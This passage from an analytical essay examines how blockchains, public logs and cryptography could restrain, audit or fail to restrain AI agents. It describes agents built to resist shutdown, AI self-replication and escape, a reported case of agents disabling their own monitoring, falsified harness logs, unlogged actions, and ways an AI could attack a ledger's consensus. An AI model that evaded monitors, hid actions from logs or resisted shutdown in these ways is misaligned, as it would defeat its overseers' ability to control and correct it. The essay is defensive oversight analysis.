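Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural sovereignty" for the condition in which no single party can stop an agent because the technology it runs on resists interference. A state's sovereignty depends on laws and on recognition by other states. An agent's would depend on six layers of technology:

- cables and data centres
- the internet's protocols
- the blockchain
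- a network of independently owned computers for hire
- trusted execution environments
- the agent's own software

"Hardness" is their word for how strongly this technology resists being overridden. An agent is harder to stop if many computers run it, if only the agent holds its keys, if nobody can change its code and if it has enough money to keep going. Hardness also makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible, because each party can reasonably say that the agent's conduct is somebody else's concern. The owner of a computer can't see what runs in the trusted execution environment, and the blockchain's nodes process every valid transaction, whatever its purpose.

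Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in 2024, shows how much money such an agent can attract. It posted provocative messages on Twitter and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its fans then launched a cryptocurrency, GOAT, whose total value peaked at $1 billion. Hu and Rong consider Truth Terminal only partly sovereign, because Twitter could have suspended its account. According to Hu and colleagues, Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's assets, with a board of trustees to guide it.

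Spore.fun comes much closer to full sovereignty. Its agents keep their keys in trusted execution environments on rented computers, issue their own tokens to raise money and can create new agents. Hu and Rong write that even the developers can't terminate an agent or reach its keys. But one participant in the interview study described adding a kill switch, which makes the server stop running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks.

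Both accounts can be true if only that rule, and no person, can trigger the switch. The switch would then remove unpopular agents, which are not necessarily the harmful ones. An agent that defrauded people while its token rose in value would keep running.

Hu and Rong acknowledge that an agent is vulnerable to failures at any layer, so one that needs all six is only as hard to stop as the weakest layer. For example, a trusted execution environment doesn't stop a computer's owner from unplugging the machine. To survive that, the agent needs another host with a copy of its key and memory.

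### Capable agents and agents that are hard to shut down

Allen and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomous" that discussions of these agents often confuse. A system has *intelligence autonomy* if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of only following fixed rules. It has *execution autonomy* if it can resist tampering, censorship and shutdown. The best AI models have a great deal of intelligence autonomy, but their operators can turn off the servers. A simple contract that pays out money on a fixed date has no intelligence, but it may be almost impossible to stop.

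A wallet only automates payments, which ordinary financial services can also do, and provides neither kind of autonomy. The contract holding an agent's money may be outside anyone's control while the model that decides how to spend it runs on a server that somebody can switch off. Much of the discussion of self-sovereign agents wrongly attributes the wallet's properties to the whole agent.

This weakens the claim that such agents are unstoppable today, but it doesn't rule out unstoppable agents in the future. Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which would have both kinds of autonomy. They say that someone could build one deliberately, or that an ordinary agent could escape and copy itself. They cite research in which models could copy themselves on the same machine and perform many, but not all, of the steps needed to spread to other machines. Identity checks were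 a particular obstacle. A network that rents computers to any wallet without checking the owner's identity would remove that obstacle.

The market figures are little help in judging how close this is. Hu and colleagues cite a total value of $10 billion for decentralised agents in December 2024, and Xia and colleagues cite $8.6 billion for roughly the same group. These are prices that speculators put on the agents' tokens, and they don't measure how much money the agents control or how hard the agents are to stop.

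### Who can revoke

The people who can stop an agent's payments may not be the ones who can shut down its servers. In the first example, the company could cancel the key and turn off the agent. In the version without an owner, nobody can cancel the key, but sellers can refuse to deal with the agent and the host can shut down its server.

Allen and colleagues point out that Circle and Tether, which issue two of the main stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions. An agent without an owner may therefore still depend on a company that can make its money useless. It could avoid this by holding ether, but its budget would then be less predictable.

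None of these outsiders has agreed to supervise the agent, and they may not know that anything is wrong. Unplugging the server can also trap the money in the contract. If that machine held the only copy of the key, nobody can return the coins to the people who deposited them.

Gong, Allen and colleagues, and the people in the interview study suggest safeguards that would leave someone in charge. Each has a cost:

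| Safeguard | How it works | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human veto | People review unusual or risky actions before they take effect | Causes delays, and people can't review millions of small payments |
| Expiry date | The agent's permission ends unless someone renews it | A missed renewal stops an honest agent |
| Circuit breaker | The wallet suspends the agent if its spending suddenly speeds up | False alarms, and a patient thief can stay below the trigger |
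| Joint control | A group of keyholders can freeze the agent or approve changes | Members may respond slowly or collude |
| "Know Your Agent" register | Each agent has a named operator and a record of its conduct | A bad record appears only after the harm |
| Loss of services | Suppliers cut off data, models or servers | The agent may find other suppliers |

Hu and colleagues object that a kill switch "defeats the purpose of trustlessness" because it leaves a person in control. This is true if one person holds the switch, but if five independent people share it, users don't have to trust any one of them, which is all that "trustless" requires.

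A contract can also let a group freeze all payments from a wallet without letting its members withdraw money. This gives the group a way to stop the agent, and it addresses the fear among builders in the study that founders could run off with the money.

The number of keyholders who must agree affects how fast the group can freeze an agent's wallet. Suppose each of five keyholders has an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour. If three must agree, the group can freeze the wallet within the hour about 94% of the time. If any one of them can do it, the chance rises to 99.97%, but a single spiteful member could then keep halting an honest agent. One compromise is to let any member freeze the wallet for two days and require three to extend the freeze.

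Developers may have a legal reason not to keep such a switch. One participant in the interview study said somebody else had launched an agent's token, but "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible". Allen and colleagues note that prosecutors in the case of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, focused on who ran the service rather than who first wrote its code. It is unclear who would be liable under that approach if nobody directs an agent's transactions. A developer who gives up all control might therefore face less liability than one who keeps an off-switch. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by holding whoever launches an agent responsible, whether or not they keep control of it.

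## When the record needs to be public

Compute accounting, chip registers and agents' spending limits all produce records that somebody may later want to check. A data centre could sign its records and give them to an auditor, as companies do with their accounts. A public ledger is worth the extra trouble only if it prevents cheating that the auditor might miss or take part in.

### Four ways to keep a log

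A data centre that records every job it runs could keep the log itself, send signed records to an auditor, submit them to a public log that outsiders watch, or post their hashes on a blockchain.

| Who keeps the record | Who could delete an entry | Who could show readers different versions | Who could refuse to record an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | The operator | The operator | The operator |
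| An auditor | The auditor, though the operator may still have a signed receipt | The auditor | The auditor |
| A public log with outside watchers | The log's keeper, but anyone who saved an earlier root can prove it | The log's keeper, until readers compare roots | The log's keeper, though the operator can try another log |
| A blockchain | A majority of the computing power or deposits | A majority, or a dishonest node that a reader relies on | A majority; a single node can only cause delay |

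The operator can rewrite its own log, including the hashes, without being detected unless someone else holds an earlier hash. An auditor can hold that hash, but the operator might bribe the auditor.

A blockchain makes bribery harder because an attacker would have to bribe more people, though sometimes fewer than its users assume. Garfinkel notes that in 2021 four mining groups controlled more than half of the computing power behind Bitcoin.

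Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that two companies that post hashes on a public blockchain can settle a later dispute without having agreed in advance whose key or service to trust. They would need such an agreement to use a signed log, a public log or a time-stamping service as evidence.

Under all four arrangements, the data centre can run a job and tell nobody.

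### Certificate Transparency

The most widely used public log of this kind works without a blockchain. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate that links its address to a public key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, so a mistake at one can endanger any site. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to spy on Gmail users in Iran.

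Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which makes such certificates visible:

1. The authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The website shows these promises to the browser, which rejects the certificate if they are missing.
4. Programs called monitors download every new entry and alert website owners to certificates for their addresses.

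Anyone can ask a log for an inclusion proof, a short Merkle proof that an entry is in the tree. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that if a log fails to add a certificate as promised, people find out only through later auditing.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a log had four entries yesterday and has six today. Today's root is

new root = H(old root ‖ h₅₆)

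where h₅₆ is the combined hash of entries 5 and 6. A monitor that saved yesterday's root needs only h₅₆ to check this. If the keeper has changed entry 2, the left half of the tree no longer matches the saved root and the check fails. Proofs for large logs need more hashes but are still short. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

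These checks are strict enough to catch accidental errors. In 2021, one bit flipped in an entry of a log called Yeti 2022. Nobody could then reproduce the log's published root, and the log stopped accepting new certificates.

The system has also caught certificate authorities breaking the rules. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. The security company Symantec had issued it and said it was a test. Symantec's first review found 23 such test certificates, but Google quickly found more in the logs. A second review found another 164 for real addresses and 2,458 for addresses nobody had registered. Google's Chrome browser later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

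A public log helps only if someone acts on what it contains. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed.

Two features of Certificate Transparency would be hard to copy for AI. Browsers enforce the logging, and the owner of a domain such as google.com can recognise a false entry because it knows which certificates it requested. If a data centre logs that job 700,000 took 400 chip-hours, the customer may be able to dispute the figure, but a stranger can't, and couldn't even read it if the log contained only hashes.

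### Public hashes of AI server software

Some AI services use a public log to show which software handles their users' requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple adds a hash of each server software release to an append-only log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Before an iPhone sends a request, it gets an attestation from the server and checks that the attested hash is in the log. If the hash isn't there, the phone doesn't send the data.

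A public log makes it harder to spy on one person. If Apple, or a government pressuring it, wanted to run altered software for a single user, the altered version's hash would have to appear in the log. Researchers could then ask what the new version was for.

The user's phone can verify that the server attested to running a published program, but not that the program is safe, so users depend on researchers to examine it. They also depend on Apple for both the phone that checks the attestation and the server chip that signs it. In 2025 Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp's AI features, in which an outside company keeps the log so that Meta can't change the list of approved software on its own.

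These logs cover what software a server runs, not how much computing it does or what the company's other servers are doing.

### Logs of what an agent did

A log of an AI agent's actions is weak evidence if the agent or its operator can edit it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents, disclosed that October, in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them.

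The record of an agent's run usually comes from its harness, the software that calls tools for the model. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness falsify 28 records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 and inserting a sentence the model had never written in the other 14. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times, because it protects whatever the harness writes, whether or not it is true.

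Anchoring, which means posting the hashes on a blockchain, prevents later changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype that records the action an agent proposed, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It keeps a hash-linked log with 100 events per block and posts a 32-byte hash for each block on the blockchain. In tests, an operator who kept two versions of a log was always detected with anchoring and never detected without it.

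At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the agent acts once a second, an intruder has at most 100 seconds to rewrite an event before its hash is on the blockchain. Anchoring every 10 events would cut this to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

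Companies have begun to sell tools for this purpose. *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* (Gillin, 2026) describes a product that gives a buyer and a seller their own signed records of a deal between their agents. A free public witness shows that each record existed by a certain time. The company's founder, Steven Mih, says that preserving a record doesn't prove that it is accurate or that it includes every action. But comparing the two records reveals any payment that appears in the buyer's and not in the seller's.

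Anchoring a log to a blockchain can't reveal an action that nobody logged. Suppose a company says that a person approves every email its agent sends. On Monday, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. On Tuesday, it sends two approved emails and a third without approval, but logs only the first two. Apart from dates and names, the two logs look alike. On both days, the signatures are valid, the hashes match and the blockchain holds the right roots. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that if leaving out a violation doesn't change the evidence, no sound test of that evidence can confirm that every action followed the rules.

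The remedy is a second record that the agent's operator doesn't write. In Zhao's example, every outgoing email passes through a mail gateway run by another team. The agent's log lists three emails with attachments and the gateway's lists four, so one is missing from the agent's log. The extra email doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved, since a person may have used the same account.

Refuting the company's claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the record of approvals is complete, one email that the agent demonstrably sent without approval is enough to disprove the claim. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs evidence covering every email.

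Dai and colleagues tested the same remedy by recording the messages between the harness and the model from outside. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, comparing this ledger with the harness's records exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The comparison also exposed an unplanted problem in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, which had rejected some of the model's replies on 19 of 28 runs and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

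*HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at five points, including every call to a model or a tool. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if someone deletes entry 42, the jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry is missing. Actions that bypass the recorders leave no gap in the numbering.

The system in *No Decision Without a Record* goes further and approves an action only after saving the record, much as a browser rejects a certificate that hasn't been logged.

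### Nuclear accounts on a shared ledger

Nuclear inspectors have long had to account for dangerous material that its owners might want to hide. Finland's nuclear regulator, the Stimson Center (an American policy institute) and the University of New South Wales built SLAFKA, a prototype to test whether a shared ledger would help, and launched it in Helsinki in March 2020. It uses a permissioned blockchain with six fictional participants: two power companies, an underground waste repository, and national, regional and international regulators.

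Each entry concerns a batch of nuclear material, with an owner, a location and a composition. Moving spent fuel from a power plant to the repository takes four steps:

1. The plant enters a shipment, and the ledger marks the batch as in transit.
2. The repository receives a notice and enters a receipt when the fuel arrives.
3. The ledger changes the owner and location. The repository can't alter the declared weight in the receipt, so it has to enter any difference as a separate remeasurement.
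4. The batch becomes "unverified" after every change, and only a regulator can mark it as verified.

The Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* describes matching shipments to receipts as one of the main benefits. Facilities see only the material they hold or are about to receive. Regulators see more and can watch changes as they happen instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report.

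The developers concluded that a ledger could meet the reporting and confidentiality rules but would not replace inspections, because putting false data on a blockchain does not correct it. They also left out one of a blockchain's main safeguards by having only the participant that proposed a transaction check whether it was valid. SLAFKA therefore tested whether the accounts could be kept on a ledger, but gave little evidence of how well the ledger would resist a dishonest participant.

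*The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards* (Yu, Putra and colleagues, 2021) describes a related prototype that simulated a supply of nuclear fuel under two national accounting systems, with national and international regulators. *Evaluating Member State Acceptance of Blockchain for Nuclear Safeguards* (Frazar, Vestergaard and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 2019 workshop with participants from nine member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as well as from companies and research institutions. The participants didn't expect a shared ledger to require new treaties or new kinds of disclosure, which would make it easier for governments to accept.

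The same accounts would suit AI chips. If a register treats each crate of chips as a batch, an inspector can calculate

missing chips = opening stock + receipts − shipments − chips counted

A site that starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 1,000 and ships 400 should have 10,600. If the inspector counts 10,570, 30 are missing. Matching entries at the factory and the data centre would make it harder for a crate to go missing on the way, unless the two sites colluded.

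The method doesn't carry over as well to chip-hours. Stored uranium is still there when an inspector comes to measure it, but a chip-hour is over as soon as the chip has run. The waste repository is a closer comparison. Once Finland buries its spent fuel more than 400 metres underground, nobody will be able to inspect it, so inspectors will depend on records made beforehand. A chip-hour can never be inspected afterwards, so the evidence has to come from monitoring the chips while they run.

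### What hashes and timing disclose

Outsiders can check a public record, but competitors and attackers can use it too. Certificate Transparency logs publish whole certificates, so a company that gets one for a site named after an unannounced product may reveal the product. Attackers also watch the logs for new sites that nobody has secured yet.

AI companies would therefore usually publish hashes and keep the details private. *Mandato* (2026) describes an agent log that replaces sensitive values with commitments, which the operator can open later in a dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. But all the keys for a batch come from one batch key, and a court that obtained it could read the whole batch.

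Even when a hash is well protected, anyone can see when it was posted and from which account. Suppose an agent posts a root after every 100 actions. A competitor who counts 36 roots in an hour knows that the agent took about 3,600 actions, and a sudden rise might show that the company is preparing a product launch. The company can hide this by posting one root an hour, no matter how busy the agent is. A data centre that posted a root each month would reveal little except that it was keeping records.

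The operator also has to preserve the private details. If it loses them, the blockchain shows that a record existed but not what it contained. An operator facing an investigation might benefit from losing them, so an auditor or a second storage company should hold an encrypted copy.

### Whether a blockchain is necessary

In *Do You Need a Blockchain?* (2018), Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais advise against using a blockchain if there is nothing to store, if only one party writes the entries, if the writers all trust one another, or if they can use a third party that everyone trusts and that is always online. Otherwise, a blockchain makes sense, and it can be permissioned if the writers are known.

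By this test, a data centre that logs its own jobs doesn't need a blockchain, because it is the only writer. It needs somebody else to keep its hashes. A chip register has many writers, including factories, shippers and data centres, but within one country they could all report to a government agency.

Garfinkel's broader reason for scepticism is that existing institutions may be good enough. People in rich countries can put money in a bank and expect to get it back. Polls find that many distrust big institutions, but they may trust complicated, unproven cryptography even less.

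Garfinkel also gives Buterin's reply that large institutions earn trust slowly and at great expense. A blockchain could let a newcomer offer a similar assurance far more cheaply, by showing that it has no more power over the record than its users. That might matter to a small company whose agents trade with strangers, but it matters less to a large AI developer, which can afford an auditor.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers of frontier AI to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Unlike a ledger, an auditor with enough access can count chips, question staff and look for jobs that nobody logged.

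A yearly audit gives a dishonest company months to alter its records. A company could prevent suspicion of this by sending the auditor a Merkle root each month, which would cost almost nothing and wouldn't require a blockchain. Publishing the roots as well would protect against an auditor who helped the company replace them.

The sceptical case is weakest for rival states. The United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's auditors, and either might suspect an international agency of favouring the other. Even so, two states wouldn't need a blockchain if they only wanted to prevent later changes to the records. Each could send the other a signed root every month. If one later produced different records, the other could publish the old root with its rival's signature.

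That arrangement doesn't settle a dispute in which one state claims it sent its root on time and the other denies receiving it. A private blockchain run by only those two states wouldn't help, because neither would have a majority if they disagreed. They need outside witnesses, such as nodes in several neutral countries or an existing public blockchain.

With a public blockchain, neither state has to approve the witnesses, but a powerful state might be able to attack it. In 2021, Garfinkel thought that repeatedly disrupting Bitcoin would probably cost billions of dollars, which a large government could afford. The states could reduce this risk by posting each root in several places, including newspapers. They would keep the underlying records private and show selected entries to inspectors, who would still have to check them against the machines.

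## How far the guarantees hold against a very capable AI

One premise of the argument for restraining an AI with a ledger is that no intelligence can break the ledger's rules, because they rest on mathematics. If every meter reading is true, every chip is sound and the AI acts only through the ledger, the restraint depends on whether the AI could break the ledger itself.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the strongest case that mathematical guarantees hold against a very capable AI. In their view, no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a false statement in mathematics or do something that a proof has ruled out. They would therefore require an AI to supply a proof that each of its actions is safe. People could check the proof without having to understand or trust the AI.

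### Proofs that any computer can check

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding one can be extremely hard because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols. Checking a proof is easier because the time it takes grows only linearly with the proof's length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of just 300 lines of code.

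Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, describes how a "provable contract" would use this:

1. People write the limits in a formal language such as Lean.
2. The AI proposes an action and attaches a proof that the action stays within the limits.
3. A small program, running on secure hardware or a blockchain, checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the program carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens.

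A smart contract has to specify in advance what to do in every situation, whereas a provable contract states only the limits and lets the AI work out how to stay within them. For example, a company could let an agent move money among 20 accounts however it liked, as long as the agent proved before each transfer that the accounts would still hold at least $4,000 in total.

The plan requires AI that can write long proofs, which barely existed in 2023. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person 2.7 years to read at one line every five seconds without a break.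 The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that further computer checks confirmed it and that a later version has only 76,000 lines.

Nobody had to trust Claude, but people did have to confirm that the theorem at the end of the proof was the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is short, and mathematicians have long agreed on how to state it.

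The claim about proofs is right if the checker works, but it covers only what somebody has proved. Most of a ledger's security rests instead on unproved assumptions about cryptography, on the people who hold the deposits, on the contracts' code, and on users who can change the rules.

### Cryptography that nobody has proved secure

Nobody has proved that SHA-256 collisions are hard to find. Cryptographers believe they are because many experts have tried to find one and failed. A proof that even one function is easy to compute but hard to reverse would also prove that P ≠ NP, an open problem in computer science.

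The signatures on most blockchains depend on a similar belief about elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding any two of them. The public key Q comes from the private key k by

Q = kG

where G is a fixed point that the computer adds to itself k times. Shortcuts reduce this to a few hundred additions. The best published way for an ordinary computer to work backwards from Q to k takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If 10,000 chips each made a billion attempts a second, they would need about 10¹⁸ years. But if an AI discovered a method that took 2⁶⁴ steps, the same chips would need 21 days.

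AI began to produce such results in 2026, though the first ones did not affect any system in use. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover the private key from a small test version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The attack took 3 hours and 42 minutes on one server. The model also made an attack on a 7-round version of the AES-128 cipher, which normally has 10 rounds, 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack remained impractical.

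Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents propose and test attacks before a researcher reviewed them. The attacks broke eight published designs. In one commitment scheme, the publisher could open a commitment as any message, so the commitment was not binding. None of the attacks solved the hard problem beneath a design; they exploited how the design used it. A ledger's users therefore need both a hard problem and a design whose security depends on it.

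On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not name any algorithms.

The US government had already issued two warnings that were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies said jointly that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) separately called the discoveries "a significant threat". Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) takes the joint statement as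 a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent.

The companies have good reason to keep the details from attackers. But users of a trustless system are supposed to be able to examine its assumptions, and here they have to take the word of two companies and a government about which ones are weak.

### A false proof that passes

Short zero-knowledge proofs are the clearest exception to "no AI can prove a falsehood". If Lean is sound, no valid Lean proof of a false statement exists. In most short zero-knowledge proof systems, there are proofs of false statements that the verifier would accept, and the system is secure only because nobody can find one in a reasonable time. Omohundro suggests using such systems to compress long proofs into short certificates. Checking would then take less computation, but the verifier would depend on the unproved assumption that finding a proof of a false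 statement is too hard.

One of these assumptions appears to have failed. In December, the Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on the blockchain, announced that the elliptic curve BN254 is insecure and told users of the privacy service Tornado Cash to withdraw their money (Halvorsen, 2026, *Buterin*). Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, adds that today's computers could carry out the attack but that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

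Tornado Cash users withdraw money by proving that they made an earlier deposit, without revealing which one. Anyone who could forge that proof could take other people's deposits. A data centre with the same ability could forge proofs about its training runs if they relied on the same elliptic curve, and the forgeries would pass the verifier's check.

The curve BN254 has extra structure that makes short proofs possible but also gives attackers another line of attack. Wallets use a curve without that structure. Cryptographers already lowered their estimate of BN254's strength in 2016. Ethereum's validators, the nodes that lock up deposits and vote on blocks, sign with BLS12-381, a different curve of the same general type as BN254. Buterin now says that BLS12-381 is no longer comfortably safe.

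A defender of cryptography can reply that the field has always worked this way, with systems earning trust by surviving attacks and users replacing the ones that fail. AI can add to that trust as well as reduce it. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November about lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that underlie much of the newer cryptography. One paper gave new methods for attacking two lattice standards with a quantum computer, but the attack would need vastly more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three supported the security of lattice systems.

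This reply is convincing for attackers about as capable as those a system has already survived. It is much weaker against an AI that is far better at mathematics than anyone who has tried to break the system, because decades of failed human attempts are weak evidence of what such an AI would find.

### Replacing the weak parts

The main remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics that quantum computers aren't known to break. Until recently, the timetable depended on when such computers would arrive. In *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025), Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, estimated that breaking a wallet's key would take about 1,500 error-corrected quantum bits. At the time, engineers could make one such bit. Drake thought the chance of an attack by 2032 was at least 1%, and probably more than 10%. He aimed to have Ethereum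 ready by 2029.

In October 2026, Drake warned that AI might break wallet signatures "in the worst case in months not years" (Stone, 2026, *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?*). Yehuda Lindell, the head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, replied that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics had weakened. The December announcements make Drake's worry more credible, but they don't settle the dispute, because nobody has said publicly that wallet signatures are among the weak systems.

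| Part of a ledger | What protects it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chains and Merkle trees | SHA-256 and similar functions | Nobody has published a practical collision |
| Bitcoin and Ethereum payments | Elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA) | The Ethereum Foundation calls ordinary wallets safe, but a large quantum computer would break them |
| Ethereum validators' votes | Signatures on the curve BLS12-381 | Buterin no longer considers them comfortably safe |
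| Many zero-knowledge proofs that contracts check | The curve BN254 | The Ethereum Foundation says that today's computers could attack it |
| Replacements for these signatures | NIST's post-quantum standards | Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings don't affect them |

Companies can replace their own systems fairly quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will reject certificate authorities' certificates that use one common type of elliptic-curve key.

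Public blockchains are slower to replace their cryptography because nobody can order their users to switch. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) describes a proposed upgrade that would replace Ethereum's wallet signatures, validator signatures and main commitment scheme. The target is mid-2028, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026), although Drake puts the danger in 2027 and 2028. Maldonado (2026), in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*, says work on the validators' part of the upgrade has sped up but has no set date. Bitcoin's equivalent proposal was still a draft in October.

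Old records are easier to protect than old keys. Before a hash function is broken, the keeper of a log can hash the whole archive with a stronger one and publish the new root. Readers can then rely on the archive as it stood when the new root was published. A signature check fixed in a chip's circuits can't be upgraded in this way. However, a permission lock that uses single-use keys needs only a secure hash function, so breaking elliptic-curve cryptography wouldn't open it.

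### What a third of the deposits would cost

Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with at least two-thirds of all deposits have voted for it. Two conflicting histories would each need two-thirds of the votes, so the two groups of voters must overlap by at least

2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3

of the deposits. Voting for both histories breaks the rules, and the two signed votes prove who did it. The protocol then confiscates the offenders' deposits.

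These fractions also tell an attacker how much ether to buy. If honest validators have deposited H and the attacker wants a share s of the new total, it must add

x = sH / (1 − s)

Suppose honest validators have deposited 36 million ether, about the total at the start of 2026. At $1,477 each, the price on 7 December 2026, the attacker would need:

| Share of deposits | Ether to add | Cost | What the attacker could do |
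|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 18 million | $26.6 billion | Stop new blocks from becoming final |
| One-half | 36 million | $53.2 billion | Keep chosen transactions out, and reverse recent blocks that aren't yet final |
| Two-thirds | 72 million | $106.4 billion | Make any valid block final without anyone else's vote |

The attacker could pay less by buying out existing depositors. A third of current deposits is 12 million ether, or $17.7 billion. Either purchase would push up the price, but the cost also falls whenever ether loses value. At ether's August 2025 peak of about $4,900, the same 12 million would have cost $59 billion.

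Even with two-thirds of the deposits, the attacker couldn't spend coins from someone else's account, because every full node checks the owner's signature. It also couldn't make an agent's wallet pay out more than its $500 daily cap. But with half the deposits, it could stop the ledger from recording the owner's request to cancel the agent's key. The agent could then keep spending $500 a day until its permission expired or the wallet ran out of money.

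Under the limits in Ethereum's 2025 Pectra upgrade, new deposits can enter at only about 57,600 ether a day, so adding 18 million would take about ten months. In that time, people might notice such a large buyer, or depositors might refuse to sell. But an AI could spread its purchases over thousands of accounts, and nobody could easily tell that the accounts had one owner.

An AI might not need to buy validators' votes, because a few large services run validators for many depositors, and breaking into enough of those services would give it their votes. Software is another weak point. In May 2023, faults in widely used validator programs twice stopped Ethereum from making blocks final, once for about 25 minutes and once for over an hour. The network recovered both times without losing money.

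All of these costs depend on validators' signatures being secure. Someone who could forge them could vote with other people's deposits, or get honest validators punished by forging pairs of conflicting votes in their names.

### Flaws in the code

In 2016, an attacker took 3.6 million ether from The DAO without breaking any cryptography or relying on a dishonest majority. The DAO's contract held investors' ether and let them withdraw it, but it sent the money before it lowered the investor's recorded balance. The attacker's program repeatedly requested another payment before the balance was lowered.

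AI models can now find flaws in smart contracts without help. SCONE-bench, which Anthropic published in December 2025, uses 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. Ten models together exploited 207 of them in simulation, taking $550 million. They took up to $4.6 million from contracts whose real attacks happened after the models' training data ended. The test also covered 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, where two models each found two new flaws, worth only $3,694.

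EVMbench, published by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, shows how fast this ability grew. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on the test of exploiting flaws, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Much stronger models have appeared since.

Defenders can use the same models to check a contract before they release it. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe agents that find and even repair flaws in advance. But defenders have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. If a contract has ten flaws and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one independently, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Repairs are also hard, because they have to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. In EVMbench, models did worse at repairing contracts than at exploiting them.

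A formal proof covers everything the code can do, so there is no need to list the flaws. The obstacle used to be labour. The original proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, was about 200,000 lines long for 8,700 lines of code, and the project took some 20 person-years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can now write formal proofs on this scale, which suggests that it could do the same for ordinary contracts. Buterin expects AI to help formally verify everything on Ethereum, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin puts privacy and quantum resistance front and center* (2026).

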